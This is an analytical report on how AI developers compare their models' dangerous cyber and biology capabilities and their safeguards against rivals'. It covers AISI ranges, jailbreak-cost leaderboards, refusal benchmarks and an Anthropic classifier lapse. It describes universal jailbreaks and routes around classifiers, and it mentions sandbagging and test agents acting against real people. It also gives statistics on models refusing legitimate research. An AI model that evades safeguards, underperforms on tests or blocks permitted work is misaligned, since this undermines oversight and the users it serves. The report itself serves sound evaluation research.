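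Comparison with an equivalent system is only one of several ways railways can justify a risk, according to Global Railway Review, and an explicit estimate is the fallback. Railways also have upper limits on the rate of technical failures that could be catastrophic. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives similar limits from other industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. These limits don't loosen when a competitor does badly. AI companies have mostly set capability thresholds instead, which don't directly specify how likely a harm is, so they have no comparable number to fall back on.

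Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The comparison is more convincing for AI accidents than for misuse, because an attacker refused by one lab may be able to switch to another. A closer parallel to misuse would be an airport that stopped screening bags because hijackers could board somewhere else.

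Biosecurity research is the main exception that Williams and colleagues mention. If several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the added risk from one more fairly low, while work on a new pathogen is more likely to seem unacceptable. They point out that this research, unlike frontier AI, is under strict regulatory oversight.

*marginal risk is bs* argues the opposite with an example from biology. In the example, a laboratory does gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous, and has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Learning that another laboratory is equally careless doesn't make that risk acceptable. One such laboratory has an 11.4% chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and the chance that at least one of two independent laboratories does so is 21.4%. The second laboratory therefore adds about 10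 percentage points, nearly as much as the first.

Both views of biology can be right. A thief could already get the virus elsewhere, so another laboratory that holds it adds little to the risk of misuse, but every laboratory adds its own chance of a leak. Rival AI models likewise matter more when assessing misuse than when assessing accidents.

### Reporting both figures

Chen and Alaga recommend that developers state which type of baseline they used, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Developers could also publish a figure for each type of baseline, which would be 52 points and one point in the invented example. Some already use both types internally. The Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that Anthropic judged a model's risk before safeguards against a fixed 2023 baseline, and considered other developers'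 conduct only when deciding which safeguards to require.

The pre-AI figure is the right one for deciding whether a capability has become dangerous enough to need special protection. Governments also need it to decide how much to spend on other defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, and whether to impose common rules on all labs. A series of pre-AI figures would show the 80% rise that twelve separate comparisons had hidden, because the starting point stays fixed. But A can't use the pre-AI figure to determine whether refusing a particular request will stop anyone.

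The post-AI figure, which measures the risk developer A's model adds when rival models are already available, can help A decide whether a particular safeguard is worth its cost or whether the same money would prevent more harm if spent elsewhere. Because rivals can change their policies, the figure should include a date and the names of the models compared. It can't show that A's model is safe, or that the industry as a whole could do without safeguards.

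Adding the open-weight comparison makes the two figures more useful. Of the 52 points in the example, 37 come from the difference between a search engine and the best open-weight model, and no company can now take that help away. Another 14 come from the rival's closed model, and the last one comes from A's new model. If A alone refused every request, successes would fall from 60 to 59. If A and its closed rivals all refused, successes would fall to 45, and only better defences outside the models could reduce them further.

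## Testing whether rival models have the same dangerous capability

The subtraction in that example works only if somebody knows how good the rival's model is. Finding out requires a comparative evaluation, in which testers run several companies' models on the same tasks. If testers wrongly find two models equal, A may drop refusals that were stopping attackers. A may also turn away legitimate scientists without stopping any attackers if testers wrongly find its model ahead.

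### Setting up a fair comparison

Testers begin by describing a threat pathway, which identifies the attacker and the steps they would take to cause harm. For a break-in at a company, the steps might be finding a weak machine, stealing passwords, moving across the network and copying a database. Testers choose tasks based on this pathway because two models with equal scores in general programming could differ a lot at stealing passwords.

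Each model then gets the same tasks, tools and budget. Testers usually set the budget in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) that Anthropic's model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. If one model got ten times another's budget, the difference in their scores would therefore partly reflect the budget.

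It can be hard to give every model the same tools. AISI used to give the models it tested internet access because real attackers have it. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AI agents used that access to act against real people in a few runs. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and had tightened the controls by October. A model tested now may have fewer tools than one tested in the spring, so a fair comparison could require retesting the earlier model.

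A model can score low because it can't do the tasks or because it refuses to. If it can solve 70% of the tasks but refuses 60% of them at random, it scores 28%. Testers need a version with its safeguards off to measure ability, and the public version to measure what a customer can get. Comparing one company's unrestricted model with a rival's public one would make the first look more dangerous relative to the second than it is. A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

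Uncertainty in a model's score comes from luck in each run and from the choice of tasks. Running the same 20 tasks fifty times gives a precise score on those 20, but it doesn't show how the model would do on others. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* accounts for both sources in its estimates by randomly resampling both tasks and runs a thousand times.

The last step is to decide whether the models differ by enough to matter. Finding no significant difference isn't enough to show that they are equal. To show that, testers choose in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter, say 10 points, and check whether the whole 95% range for the difference falls within it. If A's model solves 70 tasks out of 100 and B's solves 68, the range runs from about 11 points in B's favour to 15 in A's, which is too wide. With 400 tasks and the same percentages, it would run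 from about 4 points in B's favour to 8 in A's, which is narrow enough. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. (Both models attempt the same tasks, so comparing them task by task usually narrows the range.)

How much a difference in success rates matters depends on how many attempts the attack allows. If A's model succeeds 30% of the time and B's 20%, the gap is 10 points for an attacker who gets one attempt. With five independent attempts, the chances of at least one success are 83% and 67%, a gap of 16 points. With twenty, both chances are about 99% or higher, so the difference between the models hardly matters except for cost.

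### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI gave both models capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. It also tested them on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack.

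For the hardest capture-the-flag tasks, AISI averaged the results of five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. Its main range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

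The table combines the institute's own April and May results with the expert-level scores and first range results from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, which reported AISI's comparison of the two models.

| Test | Mythos Preview, first version tested | Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert capture-the-flag tasks | 73% in April, 68.6% in the comparison | – | 71.4% |
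| "The Last Ones", complete solves | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 |
| "Cooling Tower", complete solves | None | 3 of 10 | None |

The Decoder reported that the 2.8-point gap on expert tasks was within the margin of error. The gap was also smaller than the change in Mythos Preview's own score between the two reports. The published percentages all fit a total of 105 attempts, such as 21 tasks tried five times each, in which case GPT-5.5 would have solved 75 and Mythos Preview 72. Even if the attempts were all independent, the 95% range for the difference would run from about 10 points in Mythos Preview's favour to 15 in GPT-5.5's.

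Ten attempts at a range measure a model's success rate even less precisely. A model that succeeds in 3 out of 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and one that succeeds in 2 out of 10 could have a true rate from 3% to 56%. Telling a true rate of 20% from one of 30% would take about 290 attempts per model. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it uses every step of every attempt. The first version of Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, while the next best model in April, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

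So the finding of "similar performance" showed that a second company had a model that could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network by itself. That is a serious capability for someone who can keep trying, since a 20% chance of success per attempt becomes an 89% chance of at least one success in ten. The finding didn't show that the two models were equally good. The ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results also didn't show how either model would do against a well-defended company. Even if the models were equally good, access to them differed, since GPT-5.5 was on general sale while Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to a small group.

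The comparison also went out of date almost immediately. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved "The Last Ones" twice as often as the first version and became the first model to complete "Cooling Tower". The newer version's lead over GPT-5.5 on "The Last Ones", six solves to three, could still be luck, because two models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by at least three solves in about a quarter of such comparisons.

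Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks to compare the cyber abilities of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch, a research group, found that people who called the models equal were often right about the early version of Mythos Preview, but Anthropic's partners had received a newer one. Epoch estimated that the newer version was about 7 months ahead of the previous trend in cyber ability (90% range 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). These ranges overlap, but harder benchmarks released after the first comparisons also showed large gaps, and Epoch concluded that the newer version was much better at developing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a known weakness.

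### Later comparisons of closed models

Other companies quickly reached the level of the April tests. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and its US counterpart CAISI, four publicly released closed models had solved "The Last Ones" by July. The best two solved it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, and the leading US models completed 28.5 steps on average. The two institutes switched off the US models' safeguards for these tests, so the results show what the models could do, not what a member of the public could have obtained from them. Kimi K3, a Chinese model due for open-weight release, succeeded in one of ten attempts.

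AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, "Zero Energy", has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reported that those two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. There were 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, which is still far above zero.

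However, this result can't support a claim about counterfactual uplift, because AISI hadn't yet tested other companies' models on "Zero Energy". If Anthropic's or Google's current models can also break in, the Astra models may add little to what attackers could do with those models, but if neither company's models can, the Astra models add a great deal.

Results from CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of multi-stage attacks built by the security company Irregular, partly show whether rival models have the same dangerous capability. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that the scores different labs had reported by June could be compared with each other. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 36.7%, Mythos Preview 29.2%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both 0%. Later, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported an average of 59% for GPT-6 Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the benchmark didn't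 change in between, GPT-6 Astra was well ahead of the closed rivals tested by June. However, Irregular mentions only ten scenarios, so the scores are imprecise, and some of those rivals now have successors.

BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, updated on November 25, is the most recent test of many companies' models on one set of tasks. This small independent benchmark uses 100 simulated web systems and gives the models no source code or hints. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 22, xAI's Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash solved 21 each, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 12. The difference between 22 and 21 is not meaningful, and even the difference between 22 and 12 is of borderline significance. A system counts as solved only if the model completes all four stages, so a refusal presumably lowers the score just as a failure does.

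### Why developers' own results are hard to compare

Developers publish many more test results than government institutes do, and it is tempting to put two companies' reports side by side. Epoch AI had to deal with several differences when it built its index. A benchmark called CVE-Bench has 40 web applications with known weaknesses, but OpenAI runs only 34 of them and doesn't describe the weakness to the model. Companies also differ in how many attempts they allow. OpenAI counts a capture-the-flag task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, and allows 16 on its own cyber ranges. Anthropic allows 8 on its benchmark of flaws in cryptocurrency contracts, and AISI scores single attempts. A model with a 20% chance per attempt on every task would score:

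| Attempts allowed | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 8 | 83% |
| 12 | 93% |
| 16 | 97% |

Two companies could therefore report 20% and 93% for equally capable models. Allowing many attempts is reasonable if attackers can retry easily, but both companies would have to allow them.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) defines a relative capability assessment as a comparison of a new model with previously evaluated ones. The good practices it lists include prompting both models the same way, checking that the test questions weren't in the training data, separating refusal from inability, and comparing models at similar stages of development. The report also warns that developers may implement and score the same benchmark inconsistently.

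According to the Forum, such an assessment can show that a model's risk is acceptable in two ways. The new model may be less capable than one already judged safe without safeguards, or it may be about as capable as a model that specific safeguards have made safe, provided that the new model gets similar safeguards. The second route is easy to misuse, because a company that finds its model equal to a well-protected rival's could cite that finding to justify weaker protection, when it is actually a reason to adopt equivalent protection. The method also doesn't cover a model that is equal to a badly protected rival, because nobody has shown that the rival's model is safe.

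When a model outperforms its reference, the Forum recommends checking how close it is to a dangerous threshold. A modest improvement far below the threshold may need no further work, but even a small one near it may call for deeper tests. A company whose model is near the threshold can't rely on a benchmark tie, because a small error in the score could hide an important difference.

### How equal scores can hide unequal uplift

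A test is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer measure any remaining difference between them. AISI's set of shorter hacking tasks became saturated in spring 2026. It had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth after AISI lifted a 2.5-million-token limit.

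Irregular's tests of OpenAI's two models show that a saturated test can hide a large difference in capability. On a set of short, well-defined challenges, the newer model, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 100% in network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%. They also nearly tied at evading detection, with 52% and 51%. But on FrontierCyber, a harder set that uses real software and devices, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 34.

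Models with the same total may also be good at different things. Suppose A's and B's models each solve 50 tasks out of 100. If they solve the same 50, someone with B's model gains nothing from A's, but if there is no overlap, someone with both can solve all 100. The totals are the same in either case, so testers should publish results for each task, or at least the number of tasks that only one model solved.

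In hacking, finding a weakness and exploiting it are separate skills. Epoch AI was confident that Mythos Preview had improved a lot at exploiting weaknesses but much less sure about its improvement at finding them. Anthropic's partners reported a far larger number of serious weaknesses after they got the model, but they had also received large credits to spend on looking. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools. An attacker who already knows of a weakness might gain much more from the model than an attacker who still has to find one.

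Most benchmarks leave out ease of use, which depends partly on false alarms. Suppose two models each find ten real weaknesses, but one also reports ten false ones and the other reports ninety. An expert can eventually sort through either list, but a novice may not be able to and would get much more from the first model. Epoch thought a low rate of false alarms was one of Mythos Preview's main advantages.

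Cost can differ greatly even when both models always succeed. Constantin reports that the median successful run on "Zero Energy" cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra. A comparison of success rates would show no uplift from the newer model, but at those prices an attacker with $10,000 could pay for about 59 break-ins with it, compared with 23 with the older one.

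### Biology, with and without people

Biology has a similar mix of benchmarks, but trials with people are more informative. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) tested models from several companies on 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% correctly and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. If we treat the questions as independent, the 95% range for the difference between the two models runs from about 1 point in Gemini's favour to 14 in o3's. Both models clearly beat the experts, but the results don't show which model was better at these problems. Both models are also well over a year old.

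Answering a question correctly is different from enabling a novice to do the work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use several AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). Yet the models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't using the models as effectively as they could have. A rival model with the same benchmark score but clearer explanations might give more uplift.

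The effect was much smaller in laboratory work. The 153-person trial mentioned earlier, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), gave 77 people AI models and the other 76 only the internet. Participants attempted tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five without it. On the cell culture task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Pooling the tasks gave a ratio of about 1.4 in favour of AI, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

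A smaller trial in Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) came closer to measuring how much more one model helps than another. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, those with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Opus 4's uplift ratio was about 2.5 against the internet and 1.5 against Sonnet 4. But Sonnet 4 was also Anthropic's model, so the company could have restricted both at the same time.

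Neither these trials nor the study with the 4.7-fold odds described earlier used a rival company's model as the control. When participants could use several companies' models, the trial measured the models' combined uplift over an internet search, so it couldn't show how much of that uplift would remain if one company withdrew its model.

### A trial with rival models in the control group

To test what A's model adds for someone who can already use B's, the control group should have everything an attacker could get without A, and the other group should have all of that plus A's model. The more obvious design, which gives half the participants A's model and the other half B's, only shows which model is more helpful. An invented example with four groups shows the difference between the two designs.

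| What the group has besides a search engine | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No AI model | 8 |
| A's model | 40 |
| B's model | 40 |
| Both models | 52 |

A direct comparison of A's model with B's finds no difference. Adding A's model to B's raises the number of successes by 12, perhaps because each model is good at a step where the other is weak. If the group with both models had also scored 40, A's counterfactual uplift on this task would be zero. The group without AI supplies the pre-AI figure and shows whether the task was hard enough to measure any uplift.

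Testers would assign novices to the groups at random and give each person the same time, training and budget. The tasks would use harmless substitutes for dangerous organisms, and graders wouldn't know who had used which model. In the group with both models, it would help to record which one people used for each step. If participants ignored A's model, finding no uplift might only mean that they were used to B's.

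Such a trial would have to be large. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 40% to 50% with 80% reliability takes about 390 people in each group. If A's model adds nothing, showing with 95% confidence that it adds less than 10 percentage points takes about 300 per group. The laboratory trial had 153 people in total. Testers could reduce the numbers by scoring how many steps each person completes instead of only final success, and by assessing most participants on written plans and a smaller group on laboratory work.

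As with benchmarks, testers would have to choose between models with their safeguards off and the public versions. A would struggle to run a trial of unrestricted models on its own, because a competitor is unlikely to hand one over. AISI and CAISI are better placed to do so because they have already tested several companies' models with safeguards disabled.

All the groups would have to work at the same time, using a fixed, named version of each model. Otherwise a model could change during the trial without changing its name, as Mythos Preview did between AISI's two reports.

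## Comparing the safeguards of rival models

Tests on models with their safeguards off show what a rival's model could do for an attacker. The help an attacker gets in practice depends on how well the safeguards hold, which the earlier formula expressed as a leak rate. Testers often measure the refusal rate instead, the share of harmful requests that a model declines, because it is easier to measure, but it can be a poor guide to the leak rate.

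In an invented example, A's model refuses 99% of harmful requests that people make plainly, and B's refuses 90%. But people who spend a day trying to get around the safeguards succeed 80% of the time with A's model and only 15% with B's. Of 100 attackers, 40 ask plainly and then give up, and 60 are willing to spend the day.

| | A's model | B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate for plain requests | 99% | 90% |
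| Attackers helped after asking plainly | 0.4 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Attackers helped after a day's work | 48 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| All attackers helped | 48.4 | 13 |

A's model refuses more often than B's but helps nearly four times as many attackers. It would protect better than B's only if fewer than about 12% of attackers were willing to spend the day, and the people planning something serious are probably the ones who would.

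A high refusal rate can also hide one badly guarded topic. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on SecureBio's 542 biology prompts. The four strictest, all versions of Claude, refused 94% to 96% of the dangerous prompts. But more than 40% of the dangerous prompts they answered were on a single topic, which SecureBio does not name for safety reasons. These four models answered up to 83% of the prompts on that topic, and most of the 52 models answered all of them.

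### What a refusal rate leaves out

Testers can measure how many hours or how much money it takes to defeat a safeguard. Neither figure translates directly into a number of attackers stopped, because people can share a technique. If a technique costs $14,000 to find and the finder passes it to a thousand others, the cost is about $14 per person. The protection a safeguard gives therefore also depends on how quickly the developer notices and fixes the weakness.

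Some safeguards work after the model has answered. Suppose a project takes 20 exchanges, each with an independent 10% chance that the developer notices and bans the user. Only 12% of users would finish, even if the model never refused. A test that counts refusals would find no protection. Long projects are probably the more realistic case, since *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of AI agents on biology tasks, notes that harmful use of agents is unlikely to come from a single prompt.

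Outsiders learn about misuse detection mainly from the cases that developers publish. According to WDBO (2026), Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026 by users ranging from spyware vendors to state-sponsored propagandists. A long list of cases could mean that a company's models are often misused or that the company is good at detecting misuse.

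Banning a user achieves little if they can open another account, so detection depends on identity checks. Developers also use these checks to exempt trusted customers from some safeguards, and an attacker who passes as trusted can exploit the exemption. If a model leaks 10% of the time to the general public and 90% of the time to trusted users, and one attacker in ten can pass as trusted, the overall leak rate is 18%. A tester with an ordinary account would measure only 10%.

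These comparisons assume that attackers reach the model through its developer. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without classifiers or monitoring, and has no account for the developer to ban. Once stolen, a closed model with excellent refusals would be no better protected than an open-weight one.

Companies describe their safeguards so differently that they are hard to compare, as a Future of Life Institute comparison from autumn 2025 illustrates. Anthropic's framework specified which kinds of thieves its security should stop, and required monitoring, rapid fixes and controls for trusted users. OpenAI listed real-time classifiers and action against accounts. Google DeepMind tied its security to levels defined by the research organisation RAND, while Meta gave examples such as sanctions screening and blocking by region. xAI listed filters and safety training without linking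 them to its thresholds. The institute found no published framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, although Z.ai staff have since helped write the open-weight framework by Tse and colleagues. Even a complete set of frameworks would describe what companies intend to do without showing how long their safeguards would hold.

### How the UK AI Security Institute evaluates safeguards

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, recommends a five-step process. First, the developer states what its safeguards must prevent and, ideally, which attackers it has in mind. Second, it lists the safeguards it will use. Some stop users from getting harmful output, some keep dangerous people from getting access, and some keep the others effective as new attacks appear. Third, it gathers evidence that the safeguards work, partly from outside testers. Fourth, it sets a schedule for testing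 them again. Fifth, it argues from the evidence that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to. The process doesn't cover protection of the weights against theft, which needs a separate assessment.

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from May 2025, describes one way to decide how much effort it should take to get past a model's safeguards. Testers pose as attackers and record how much effort they need. If they can't test everything at once, they test the parts separately and combine the results. The developer puts these results into an uplift model, along with evidence about the AI model's abilities and who might attack, to estimate how much misuse the safeguards would deter. After release, the developer keeps the estimate current by continuing to test or by rewarding people who report weaknesses. If the risk becomes unacceptable, the developer strengthens the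 safeguards or changes how it offers the model.

AISI's testers look mainly for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. By December 2025, AISI had found one for every system it had tested, but the effort required varied enormously. Expert testers broke the biological safeguards of one leading model in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than 7 hours and a new technique to break those of another released six months later.

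Differences between companies were also large. Davies (2025) said in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, that the latest models from some providers took about 30 minutes to break and those from others about 5 hours. One model took 5 hours to break for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful requests. More capable models weren't much harder to break. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness, and AISI attributes most of the progress to companies' investment in defences. A rival's equally capable model may therefore have much weaker safeguards, which a capability test won't reveal.

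Davies calls expert time a rough measure. It depends on what the testers already know, and a novice would probably take far longer. Hours of human effort from 2025 may also overstate how well the same defences would hold now, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Results from tests of several companies' models

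AISI didn't name the models in its published comparison, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, names the ones it tested. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four companies' models and estimated how much an attacker with its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. It found universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro at an estimated cost of under $300, and for Grok 4.5 at $58 across chemical, biological and cyber requests, or $24 for cyber alone.

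FAR.AI's failure to break two models is consistent with AISI's record of breaking everything it has tested. FAR.AI's headline figures assume an attacker who makes little effort, and it held some attacks back. For some of the models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. A state or a well-funded group could easily afford $14,000.

Refusal tests produce a different ranking. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) sent each of 19 models 15 protein-design requests that openly sought something harmful, repeating each request five times. The table compares its results for four companies with those of the other two tests.

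| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful requests refused, May 2026 (Weidener and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.7: 100% | GPT-5.5: 100% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: 96% | Grok 4.20: 100% |
| Dangerous biology prompts refused, May and then July 2026 (Marshall and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.8: 95%, 95% | GPT-5.5: 67%, 52% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 46%, 74% | Grok 4.20: 80%, 68% |
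| Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak, July 2026 (FAR.AI) | Claude Fable 5: over $14,000 | GPT-5.6 Sol: over $14,000 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: under $300 | Grok 4.5: $58 |

Google's model comes close to the invented example. It refused 96% of openly harmful requests in May, and in July a few hundred dollars' worth of automated attempts was enough to break it. Grok 4.20 refused more of SecureBio's dangerous prompts than GPT-5.5 in both months, but Grok 4.5 was far cheaper to break than GPT-5.6 Sol. (These are newer versions, so part of the reversal could reflect changes in the models.)

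The middle row also shows that refusal rates for three of the four models changed by 12 to 28 points within weeks. Gemini's improvement coincided with a switch to refusals by a filter on Google's servers that had refused nothing in May. A company's May assessment of Google's safeguards would have been wrong by July, and a July assessment based only on refusals might have missed how easy the safeguards were to defeat.

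Two refusal tests can give very different results for the same model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of the prompts in *RefusalBench*'s main set, more than any of the other 18 models, but less than 30% of the dangerous prompts in *BioTIER*. The *RefusalBench* set contains research questions that a legitimate scientist might ask, a third of them about ordinary human proteins, so refusing nearly all of it isn't a sign of good safeguards.

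Weidener and colleagues prefer a score that takes the share of dual-use prompts a model refuses and subtracts the share of benign prompts it refuses. A model that refuses everything scores zero, as does one that refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. The score is a better measure than overall refusal rate of whether a model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart, but it doesn't measure how well a model resists persistent attackers.

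*BioSecBench-Refusal* tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on routine research tasks and on tasks that concealed a biological threat. The leading models missed many of the threats but also refused a significant share of the routine work, with large differences between providers.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The tests mainly covered behavior such as flattery, deception and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models or o3 to help with simulated misuse, including requests related to biological weapons. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but did somewhat worse than o3 and o4-mini on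 its jailbreak tests. The Claude models also declined up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, which kept their error rate down but made them less useful.

Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models so that the tests could run. The results therefore compare the models' trained behaviour, not the full protection a customer would have encountered. Both companies have since released successors to all of these models. The exercise did show that competitors can arrange such access to each other's models, which is otherwise hard to get.

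*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a wider survey from the same summer by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested 18 models from seven developers and found that many combined strong dual-use knowledge of biology and chemistry with inadequate safeguards. The laboratory couldn't rule out that most of them belonged in its "yellow zone", which calls for stronger protection and controlled release. The report's February 2026 update covers five other kinds of risk but not biology or chemistry.

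Marshall and colleagues report more recent, mixed results for biology. Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused only about 9% to 12% of dangerous prompts, while the 3.x models refused 45% to 54% when first tested. OpenAI's refusal rates rose from 11–26% in the GPT-4 series to roughly 47–73% in the GPT-5 series. But Mistral's models refused about 10%, DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%, and no open-weight model refused more than 47.1%. So the Shanghai finding still holds for much of the market, though less so for the largest US companies.

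### Why outsiders and owners misjudge safeguards

Davies observes that jailbreaking looks very easy on social media and very hard in some company papers. Both impressions can be accurate, because a company may have strong safeguards for biology and almost none for other topics. A screenshot of a rival's model producing offensive text is therefore very weak evidence of how it would handle a question about a virus.

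Much of the better evidence is secret, for good reasons. Attackers could use a detailed account of a classifier's weaknesses, and AISI accepts that developers may withhold commercially sensitive details from some of the people involved. According to FAR.AI, until recently companies mostly described their safeguards in their own terms and compared each model with its predecessor. So a company that wants to relax its own rules because a rival's safeguards are weaker may be guessing about how the two compare.

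Even a model's owner can be wrong about its safeguards. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, its classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so the traffic never reached a reviewer. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

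Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. But it said the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems exist, and it raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

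Testers using ordinary accounts couldn't have found this gap. In December 2025, AISI credited Anthropic's classifiers, among other measures, for the industry's progress on biological misuse, while Anthropic's biological classifiers weren't running for those 50,000 people. AISI may have been right about the public version. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests that when someone claims to have beaten a company's classifiers, there is a good chance they found a route the classifiers didn't cover. In a similar case in spring 2026, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. The key gave them about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview without its biological blocking, though nobody took the weights.

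The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. This is weak evidence that rivals have fewer gaps, since they may not have looked for them or may have chosen not to publish. Ranking companies by the failures they have disclosed would penalise those that disclose most.

### What refusals cost legitimate researchers

The strictest models also refuse the largest number of legitimate questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of SecureBio's dangerous prompts but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, while most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless ones. SecureBio deliberately included harmless questions about sensitive subjects, and the refusals were concentrated there. The 76.3% figure therefore understates how often the model answers ordinary biology questions, though it may be about right for people who work on those sensitive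 subjects.

A refusal is more disruptive when the model is one part of an automated project. Weidener and colleagues point out that if an AI agent coordinating a protein's design refuses one step, the whole process stops. They cite an earlier test in which three of six leading models refused every protein-design task.

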